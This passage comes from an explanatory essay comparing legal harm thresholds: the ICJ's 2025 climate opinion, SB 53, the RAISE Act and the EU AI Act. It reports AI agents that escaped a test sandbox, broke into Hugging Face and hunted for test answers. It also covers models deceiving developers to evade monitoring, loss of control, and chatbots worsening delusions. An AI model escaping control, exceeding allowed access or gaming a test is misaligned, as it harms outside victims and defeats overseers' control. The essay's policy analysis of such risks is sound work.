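| Stockholm Declaration, 1972 | Damage to the environment | Other states, or areas beyond national jurisdiction |
| ICJ opinion on nuclear weapons, 1996 | Respect for the environment | Other states, or areas beyond national control |
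| International Law Commission's articles, 2001 | Risk of significant harm through "physical consequences" | Places under another state's jurisdiction or control |
| ICJ opinion on climate change, 2025 | Risk of significant harm to the environment | Anywhere, including the climate system |

The Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference, set out a duty to prevent environmental damage beyond a state's borders, but it was not binding. In 1996 the International Court of Justice accepted a very similar duty as part of international law. Both versions cover areas outside any country, such as the high seas, so the damage no longer had to be in a neighbouring country.

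The 2001 articles are narrower. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote them to cover hazardous but lawful activities, and limited them to harm through "physical consequences" in places that another state controls. A chemical leak into a neighbour's river would count, but a central bank's decision that ruined the neighbour's economy would not. The Commission explained in its commentary that it left out harm from economic and social policies to keep the subject manageable, so the limit may not come from the smelter case, even though it resembles it. The limit doesn't exclude climate change, since floods and heatwaves are physical.

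### What the ICJ decided in 2025

In March 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what international law requires of states on climate change. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) traces the request to a campaign by students from the Pacific Islands. The judges answered on 23 July 2025 and were unanimous on every point in the formal conclusions. The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). An advisory opinion does not bind states, but the ICJ rarely departs from its own reasoning.

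In its advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ traced the duty to prevent environmental harm back to Trail Smelter (paragraph 272), relied on its 1996 opinion, and held that the duty is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm" (paragraph 134). Some governments had argued that the duty covered only direct cross-border harm, the kind the Court had dealt with before (paragraph 133). Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) points out that the Court's judgments on this duty did all come from disputes about transboundary effects.

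The judges then dealt with harm from many sources. A risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and companies, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share (paragraph 276). With climate change, the risk comes from the sum of all emissions over time, and a state may have to prevent emissions from an activity that is insignificant on its own (paragraph 277). The duty applies even when the conduct is diffuse (paragraph 279). This reading has the same effect as an *aggregation clause*, a treaty provision that counts related events together when testing them against a threshold. The governments with the 20 smelters could no longer escape the duty by arguing that $3,900 is a small sum.

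The ICJ also said that a state can break the rule before anyone proves damage. The Trail tribunal started from an injury and asked who had caused it. Under the 2025 opinion, the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm (paragraph 274). A state breaches it by failing to act with due diligence, which requires using all reasonably available means to prevent the harm (paragraph 135). For the climate, this standard is "stringent" (paragraph 138). A state may act unlawfully by failing to take appropriate action against emissions, including by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them, though emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself unlawful (paragraph 427). When companies cause the emissions, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them (paragraph 428). The Committee Against Torture applied similar reasoning to private violence.

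A court can therefore find a breach without proof that it caused any damage (paragraph 433). Völkerrechtsblog calls this a crucial clarification, because some of the ICJ's earlier judgments had seemed to require actual harm. Because states owe these duties to all other states, any state can demand that another stop breaking them, but a state that has not suffered harm cannot claim compensation for itself (paragraphs 440 to 443).

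### One state's share of one injury

A victim seeking compensation still has to prove causation. Some governments told the ICJ that causation was impossible to prove for something as diffuse as climate change, and others argued that judges should presume it. The ICJ rejected both arguments (paragraph 435). It kept its existing test, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful act and the injury, and said the test was flexible enough for climate cases (paragraph 436).

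Applying it takes two steps (paragraph 437). The first is to ask whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, which science can often answer. The second is to ask how much of the resulting damage a particular state is responsible for, which judges must work out case by case. The United Nations text describes the link between a state's conduct and the damage as "more tenuous" than with local pollution, though not impossible to establish (paragraph 438).

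Suppose a storm does $50 million of damage to an island's harbour, and scientists attribute 40% of the damage, or $20 million, to climate change. The share of a country responsible for 2% of all emissions would be $400,000. But the country would owe only for emissions that resulted from its failures of due diligence, because only those failures are unlawful. If they account for a quarter of its emissions, the claim falls to $100,000, which might not cover the island's legal costs. The country could dispute each of these percentages. The calculation also assumes that damage should be divided in proportion to emissions, which the ICJ did not decide.

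It did remove some obstacles. Scientists can determine each state's total contribution to emissions (paragraph 429). Where several states have contributed to an injury, a court can hold each responsible for part of it (paragraph 430), and the victim can sue one without suing the rest (paragraphs 430 and 431). If the exact extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a lump sum (paragraph 454), much as the Trail tribunal estimated damage it couldn't measure.

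Timing is another difficulty, because climate change is also *gradual harm*, which builds up with no clear moment of onset. The ICJ noted that a breach might not consist of a single act at one time (paragraph 423). Some governments wanted the court to apply existing rules on continuing acts and on composite acts, where a series of acts together amounts to a breach, but it left the question to future cases. The answer could change the size of a claim, since a breach that began in 1990 would cover far more emissions than one that began in 2015.

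### Criticism and use in other courts

Hunter and colleagues report that two judges who supported the outcome thought the ICJ should have gone further. Judge Yusuf called its approach "excessively formalistic" because it applied one abstract framework to all states, regardless of their past emissions. He thought the General Assembly deserved a more concrete answer about the consequences for the states responsible. Judge Bhandari wanted the court to say more about the principle that polluters should pay, and suggested claims commissions to handle a potentially vast number of cases.

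Customary law can be inferred from what states do or from general principles, and the legal scholar Benoit Mayer has raised the more basic problem that these methods may conflict. Nearly every state had emitted greenhouse gases for decades, and that conduct is weak evidence of a duty to prevent emissions. In *Climate Change Mitigation as an Obligation under Customary International Law* (2022), Mayer nevertheless thought international courts would probably find such a duty by following their usual method. After the ICJ did so, he argued in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (2026) that the content of the duty is still unclear, as is how a court could tell whether a state has complied. He reads the ICJ's opinion as suggesting that courts could use a set of indicators to judge a state's efforts as a whole.

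National courts began citing the opinion within months. The cases that Hunter and colleagues describe include these:

- In September 2025, Canada's Federal Court struck out a constitutional climate claim because of faults in its drafting, but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. It accepted that the opinion could influence how Canadian courts interpret domestic law.
- In January 2026, a Dutch court used the opinion in a case about protecting residents of the Caribbean island of Bonaire. It held that formally adopting a climate policy is not enough if the state has to achieve a result. An appeal is pending.
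- In February 2026, Mexico's Supreme Court cited it in a case about a national park, and allowed people living nearby to sue without proving that they had personally suffered harm.
- In June 2026, a Paris court ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to include emissions from customers burning its products in its plan for managing environmental risks. The judges relied mainly on other sources, used the opinion as further support, and refused to set targets for cutting emissions. The company must revise the plan while an appeal is pending.
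- In August 2026, South Africa's Constitutional Court cited it in a ruling that restored an order cancelling an oil and gas exploration right.

These courts used the ICJ's opinion to interpret national law or to examine what a government or company had failed to do, and the ICJ had made those questions easier to answer. None of the courts had to calculate one country's share of another country's loss.

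The United States notified the UN in February 2026 that it was leaving the main climate treaty, with effect a year later. It will still have a duty to prevent harm, because customary law applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations* (2025) explains. It is less clear whether leaving could itself be unlawful. An analysis on Verfassungsblog notes that the ICJ did not say whether withdrawing from the climate treaties might breach the customary duty to cooperate.

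### Why did it take 84 years?

Limited scientific knowledge explains roughly the first half of the delay. In 1941 few scientists thought that burning fuel was warming the planet, so no court could have applied the Trail rule to it. This reason had largely disappeared by 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first assessment. About 42% of the greenhouse gases that people had emitted by 2019 were emitted after 1990 (paragraph 149). The damage that one country's emissions did to another remained difficult to measure for longer, but the ICJ didn't need such measurements to decide that the duty existed.

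The narrow precedent explains less of the delay. By 1972 the rule no longer referred to fumes or required a victim in another state's territory, and by 1996 the ICJ had accepted both changes. The smelter case probably led lawyers to expect pollution cases to involve one source and one set of damaged fields, and later disputes between neighbours would have strengthened that expectation. But no judgment had excluded harm from many sources. The ICJ also cannot give an advisory opinion until a UN body requests one. Lawyers were discussing such a request for low-lying islands in 1990, and Palau called for one in 2011, but the General Assembly did not make it until 2023.

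Political resistance is the best explanation for the years after 1990. Governments were willing to negotiate about pollution with many sources, but they repeatedly kept liability out of the agreements. They had already done so in a footnote to the 1979 Convention. Scientists working under that treaty later published estimates of how much sulphur each country was sending to the others, and governments used these figures to bargain over cuts rather than to sue. Governments excluded liability again in 2015, when the decision adopting the Paris Agreement stated that the Agreement's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation (paragraph 415).

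In the 2025 proceedings, some large emitters argued that the climate treaties took precedence over other law. The ICJ rejected this argument, and IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) treats that rejection as crucial. If the ICJ had accepted the argument, states could have replaced the general duty with treaties that avoided the subject of compensation, and a wider reading of Trail Smelter would have made little difference.

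## Which AI harms do present legal thresholds leave out?

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice added up the emissions of many countries and treated the total as one risk. The first American laws on the most powerful AI models don't add up harms this way. Their highest threshold applies to "a single incident", as the waterworks ban did.

### What the laws count

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that develop *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Two of its definitions are easy to confuse.

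A "catastrophic risk" is something that might happen. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
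- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, and then follow it.

A "critical safety incident" is usually something that has already happened. A developer must report one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

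- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

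The figure of 50 therefore matters less for reporting than it seems to. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, the developer has to report the incident.

SB 53 is also wider than the waterworks ban in two ways. It defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data could count towards the billion-dollar threshold even if every machine still worked. It also regulates private developers, whereas the waterworks ban covered only states, though it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. But like the ban, it requires a single event and a very large loss for a risk to count as catastrophic.

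The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two definitions almost word for word. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, starting when they have good reason to believe it has occurred. Repeat violations carry a maximum penalty of $3 million each, compared with $1 million in California. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

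Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold, which a single death is enough to meet. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The article only defines the term, and the rules on who must report such incidents and when are set out in other articles.

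### Forty small disasters

Suppose an AI model that helps to run hospitals causes 40 separate incidents in a year, and three people die in each. The total of 120 deaths is more than twice SB 53's threshold of 50, but no single incident comes close to it. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths wouldn't change this, because it would still apply to each incident separately. Similarly, if each incident destroyed $30 million of property, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would pass the $1 billion threshold.

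If the developer lost control of the model each time, each incident would be a critical safety incident, and California would receive 40 reports. But the danger of another such incident is not a catastrophic risk, so the developer wouldn't have to address it in its published plan. An employee who warned the authorities about that danger might also go unprotected, because the law's whistleblower rules cover dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk" and violations of the law itself.

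If the model stayed under control but recommended the wrong doses, California would probably receive no reports. Under the EU's definition, all 40 incidents would be serious whether or not the model stayed under control.

California's attorney general could argue that the 40 incidents were one incident, especially if a single faulty update caused them all. SB 53 does not define "incident", and it requires courts to interpret its provisions liberally. However, an earlier draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A court might conclude that legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" to prevent separate incidents from being combined.

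### Catastrophes that nobody had seen

The findings at the start of SB 53 name no past incident. They express concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In a press release, the law's author, Scott Wiener, cited growing evidence of what models could do. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

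So the thresholds came from an imagined catastrophe. The drafting history gives little support to the idea that this narrowed them, although an imagined catastrophe could narrow a rule much as a real one could. Someone who imagines an engineered pandemic or a national blackout will probably picture one event with many victims. The table compares the bill's July 2025 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises, with the law enacted in September.

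| | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What counts together | A single incident, scheme, or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Stolen weights | Reportable without any harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
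| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The 120 hospital deaths would have passed the July draft's threshold of 100 if they belonged to one course of conduct, but they don't pass the enacted law's threshold of 50.

The same fears lay behind both versions, so the fears can't explain the difference. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The committee did not explain each change of wording, so the reason for dropping "course of conduct" is less certain. The 2024 bill had included something similar. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI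 Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, "a series of attacks" could also meet that bill's threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which was mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

SB 53 had no founding incident, so it is not an example of one narrowing a legal definition. The record suggests that bargaining shaped the definition instead, and lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 broadened it.

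The EU's definition changed in a similar direction. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, a phrase also used in European medical device rules. The final text omits those words, so near misses no longer count, but it adds breaches of fundamental rights. Product safety law is a more likely model for this definition than any famous AI failure.

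### Ten incidents on trial

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out which real AI incidents a set of criteria would catch. They designed a framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
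3. Is it serious enough to act on before any harm is confirmed? This covers help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights and loss of developer control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
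7. Has it done irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The researchers then applied these criteria to ten incidents and varied the facts to see when the classifications would change. They classified five incidents as "escalate", meaning that countries should coordinate a response. Two were "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, and three were "discard".

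- The five to escalate were a state-backed spying campaign that used an AI coding tool, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted propaganda in AI training data.
- The two alerts were an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
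- The three to discard were an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the last case AI might have helped to detect the danger, but it did not cause the attack.

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which the role of AI was clear. It was harder to apply to Grok, which thousands of people, acting independently, used to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of children. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that a single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the pattern across millions of images would rate 4 or 5. The framework escalated the case only because the fourth criterion let assessors group the images.

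The chatbot case has no starting point. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is roughly 500,000 people. Gomez and colleagues also apply that figure to suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI gave a separate, higher number for those. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since some users would have had these symptoms anyway. But if chatbots made even 1% of these people worse, that would be 5,000 people, even though no single conversation would look like a disaster.

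These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on ten incidents they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. Escalating the Grok and chatbot distress cases required a severity of at least 4, but neither case reached 4 in any category of harm when the researchers compared it with the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way of combining those scores. The decision to escalate must therefore have depended partly on a judgment that the harm was obviously severe.

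The researchers also did not test the ten incidents against SB 53 or the AI Act, so "five out of ten" doesn't measure how many incidents those laws miss. Their criticism comes from comparing the laws' wording with the difficulties they ran into. They describe four patterns.

Laws often require confirmed harm, even for dangers that people should act on earlier. A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights but have no way to learn whether the thief has hurt anybody. Laws also assess each incident alone, which leaves out the Grok images and the 40 hospital incidents. The researchers also object to thresholds that developers can't realistically test. To apply the EU's category on fundamental rights, a developer would need to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in the company's data.

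The remaining pattern is what Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions", low-level harms that continue across a large population without a beginning or an end. Rules written for events handle these badly. Treating chatbot distress as an incident would put officials on permanent alert, because it is always happening and always international, but excluding it would mean they never hear about it. The researchers recommend that regulators watch for abnormal changes in the rate of harm.

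Their account of SB 53 mixes up the law's two definitions. They present 50 people and $1 billion as the threshold for an incident, although a single injury is enough after a loss of control. They also quote the rule on stolen model weights from the whistleblower chapter, where property damage counts too. In the chapter that requires developers to report incidents, only death or bodily injury counts. Most of their criticism still holds. A developer would probably not have to report their hypothetical data breach, which causes psychological harm among 10,000 users, because psychological harm is not obviously "bodily injury".

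### Harm without an incident

Some researchers worry about changes so slow that even grouping incidents would not reveal them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, who gradually lose the bargaining power that made organisations listen to them. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers may lobby for laws that suit the company rather than workers.

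In this account, no AI system has to disobey anyone or seize power, and every step may be legal and even useful. SB 53 would never apply, since replacing a clerk isn't an incident. A red line would also be hard to draw, because governments would have to choose which replacement to forbid, the first clerk or the millionth. Red lines may be the wrong tool for this harm, and taxes, labour law or competition law might suit it better. Slow change also leaves more time to respond than a cyberattack does, although people can waste that time if they don't notice the change.

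The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. An investigator who looked only at the final shock might conclude that AI had little to do with the collapse.

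Both works are arguments about the future, and small effects may not add up over time. Suppose a chatbot secretly argues against its users' views on some policy and moves opinion by one percentage point a month. If none of the change wore off, opinion would move 60 points in five years. But if half of the accumulated change wore off each month before the chatbot added another point, the total would never reach two points, however long people used it.

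The danger of hidden nudges therefore depends on both how many there are and how quickly their effects fade. Fading effects are a weaker reason to dismiss gradual disempowerment, because it could happen without anyone changing their mind.

There is a little evidence of harm accumulating in ordinary chatbot use. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might be undermining users' judgment. The analysis measured the potential for harm, not actual harm. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

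### What the red-line proposals cover

Most proposals for international red lines don't define them by numbers of deaths. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of scientists' meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers or regulators about these dangers.

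Only the red line on cyberattacks depends on the amount of damage. It requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", which can occur without a broken machine or a death, and its wording doesn't limit this to harm from a single incident. A computer worm that took $100 from each of ten million people could cross it.

But the statement's list, which it describes as non-exhaustive, leaves out most of the harms in this section. Neither Grok's images nor a chatbot that worsened its users' delusions would cross any of the five lines. The line on power-seeking comes closest to covering gradual disempowerment, but it only forbids AI systems from taking power, so people could still hand power over to them.

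The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines has a wider scope. Besides engineered pandemics and threats to security, it warns of disinformation, the manipulation of individuals, mass unemployment and violations of human rights. Some of these harms develop slowly and are spread over millions of people. It was easier for the Call to be broad because it left governments to decide the actual lines.

That December, the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law, gathered experts in London to work out more specific red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a closed session where 76 participants from 16 countries identified seven areas: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. These had notable support in the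 discussion groups but not full consensus. A separate session dealt with preparing for serious AI incidents.

Gradual and diffuse harms get a good deal of attention here. One proposed line would forbid AI systems to encourage self-harm. That rule would apply to each conversation, with no need to count victims. Another would bar the release of a system that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". Unlike SB 53, this condition adds together the people affected, but it measures them as a proportion of users. The 500,000 people in OpenAI's figures were only 0.07% of weekly users, which is not a large proportion. A company with 1,000 users could cross this line by manipulating half of them, while a very large one could harm far more people without crossing it.

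The participants also argued about proof. Psychological effects vary from person to person and often appear late, so it is hard to show that a particular system caused a particular injury. Several participants thought that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could prevent systemic harms from ever being addressed. Others warned that broad bans on children's use of AI might violate their right to free expression. Some participants wanted a ban on autonomous weight updates, which raises fewer problems of proof because an inspector can check how a system works before it hurts someone.

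### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint that Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. News reports collected by the AI Incident Database describe further victims, including a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

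An AI system had escaped its developer's control and attacked strangers, which is close to what legislators feared when they wrote SB 53. But nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI announced it.

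Only the deception category might have applied, because it requires no injury. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI or that the escape showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Someone could reasonably argue that a model able to do this to Hugging Face might do the same to a power grid.

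The July 2025 draft might well have covered the incident. It included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and a company that has to investigate and repair its systems after an intrusion has lost money. If so, the law didn't cover the first famous loss of control, less than a year later, because of a concession to the bill's opponents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the gap a mistake.

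Article 3(49) is most likely to cover the break-in through its category on fundamental rights, if the datasets contained Europeans' personal information. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests that the disruption was irreversible. The AI Act also generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. By contrast, the break-in would cross the IDAIS line on cyberattacks if the losses were serious enough, and it fits the Athens participants' concerns about cyberattacks and loss of control. An automated monitor on the OECD's website labelled it an AI incident, but the entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), carries a warning that such entries are not official views.

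California can still use other laws when an incident falls below the reporting threshold. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older, more general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has decided the case yet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that it is being singled out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the allegation is right, it shows how little repetition matters under SB 53. Even 80 losses of control require no report if they injure nobody and none meets the deception test.

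The break-in also complicates a claim by Gomez and colleagues that developers are usually the only ones who can see an AI danger before it causes harm. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. A rule requiring only the developer to report would have depended on OpenAI, which noticed after Hugging Face did.

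Lawmakers soon proposed new rules, and most of them, including those below, could apply to a model that has never hacked anyone. A news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes one federal bill that would let authorities halt AI models and another that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

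OpenAI's proposal stays much closer to the facts. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to watch for conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the duty would apply even if nobody had been hurt, so the proposal would widen the present law. It would add to SB 53's existing categories without narrowing them.

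As a red line on its own, however, it would turn several details of the break-in into conditions: an outside victim, a security barrier and secret information. An agent that took over its developer's own computers would not cross it, although the agents in July also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An agent that shut down a hospital network without reading any of its files would not cross it either. The line would also leave out harms that don't involve bypassing security. Grok's users did not bypass anyone's security, and neither does a chatbot that feeds the delusions of someone who chose to talk to it. Nor does a model that a hospital allows to edit its dosing records, even if it gets a few of them wrong each week and patients die one at a time.

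## How can a red line be precise without copying one incident?

OpenAI's proposal closely follows the facts of the Hugging Face break-in, but a company could at least tell what it had to watch for. If drafters remove every detail of an incident from a rule, they may produce one that nobody can obey or enforce. For example, "AI must not gravely harm the public" might be an even worse rule than the waterworks ban, which is already a bad one.

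### The case for a narrow rule

Suppose crossing a red line carries a prison sentence, and an engineer at a water company approves a software update that later cuts off a hospital's water. If the red line bans "gravely harming the public", she could not have known when she approved the update whether she was committing a crime. The Rome Statute's rule of strict interpretation, in article 22(2), protects people in her position.

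But the engineer needs a precise rule, and a precise rule can be very wide. "Nobody may sell alcohol" covers millions of sales and leaves little room for doubt. A ban on AI systems that damage "waterworks of historic importance" covers almost nothing, and people could still argue for years about what it means. Article 22(3) of the Rome Statute also leaves open whether conduct outside the Statute's definitions is criminal under other international law. Governments could likewise write a tight criminal offence for individuals and a wider prohibition for states and companies.

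The need for states to consent is a better argument for truly narrow rules. The drafters of the Genocide Convention left political groups out of the definition partly so that more governments would ratify it. If 150 governments would sign a ban on wrecking waterworks and only 20 would sign a ban on disabling any essential service, the narrow ban might save more lives, especially if those 20 were never likely to disable one anyway.

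Inspectors also need something they can check. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with older dangerous industries. American nuclear operators, for example, have to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year of operation, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. A regulator can set such numbers by deciding how much risk is acceptable, without copying the death toll of any accident. Britain relies less on numbers and asks operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible, so its regulator has to judge each plant separately. That is manageable for nuclear plants but would be much harder for thousands of AI systems. Nobody can yet calculate an AI system's chance of disaster nearly as confidently as engineers can calculate a reactor's.

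Behrens and Özcan also observe that several industries got their safety thresholds only after a widely publicized accident. The United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Governments may well write AI red lines in similar circumstances, so it matters whether drafters have methods for keeping the details of one incident out of the definition.

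A vague rule can also become narrow through enforcement. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable worried that red lines would be purely symbolic unless someone could verify compliance. They discussed "meaningful human control" of weapons. An inspector may see that an officer approved an attack but not whether the officer gave it any thought. Officials with a vague rule and a small staff will probably pursue the cases nobody can dispute, which are the ones most like the founding incident.

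Lowering the threshold does not always help, because some harm is constant and worldwide. If governments had to hold emergency talks whenever chatbots seriously worsened the mental health of 1,000 people in two or more countries, they might have to meet every week. A threshold crossed that often would not help them tell a terrible week from a normal one.

### A purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad ban with precise lists. Article II, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. For example,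 a city can keep tonnes of chlorine to purify its water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an army loads it into a bomb.

The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* says that most people picture a chemical weapon as a bomb or artillery shell filled with poison, but a definition based on this picture would cover only a small part of what the Chemical Weapons Convention bans. The drafters therefore did not base the definition on this familiar example.

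They also wrote three lists, called schedules, which inspectors use to monitor particular chemicals. The schedules do not limit the ban. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) explains why this turned out to be important. The schedules stayed the same for 23 years, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had worked on a new group of nerve agents, the novichoks. In March 2018 someone used a novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Governments agreed in November 2019 to add such chemicals to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020.

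In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a different novichok. The governments had tried to plan for variations. By Kelle's count, the formula for a single new family covers about 300 billion possible chemicals, but the poison used on Navalny still wasn't on the list. It was a chemical weapon under the treaty anyway, because the general-purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

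The original list also reflected the weapons armies had already built. It left out the carbamates, which attack the same enzyme as sarin. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* suggests they were probably omitted because the United States had researched them but never made them into weapons. Drafters who list only known AI attacks could make the same mistake.

The general-purpose criterion has drawbacks too. A customs officer can compare a label with a list, but can't see what the buyer intends. Even the list is hard to use without training in chemistry, because many entries describe families of molecules rather than named substances. A broad definition also doesn't make governments cooperate. When 45 countries asked Russia questions about Navalny in October 2021, Russia sent a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions.

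Another weakness of a broad ban is that it depends on its exceptions. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Governments disagreed for years about whether the exception allowed such chemicals, which act on the central nervous system.

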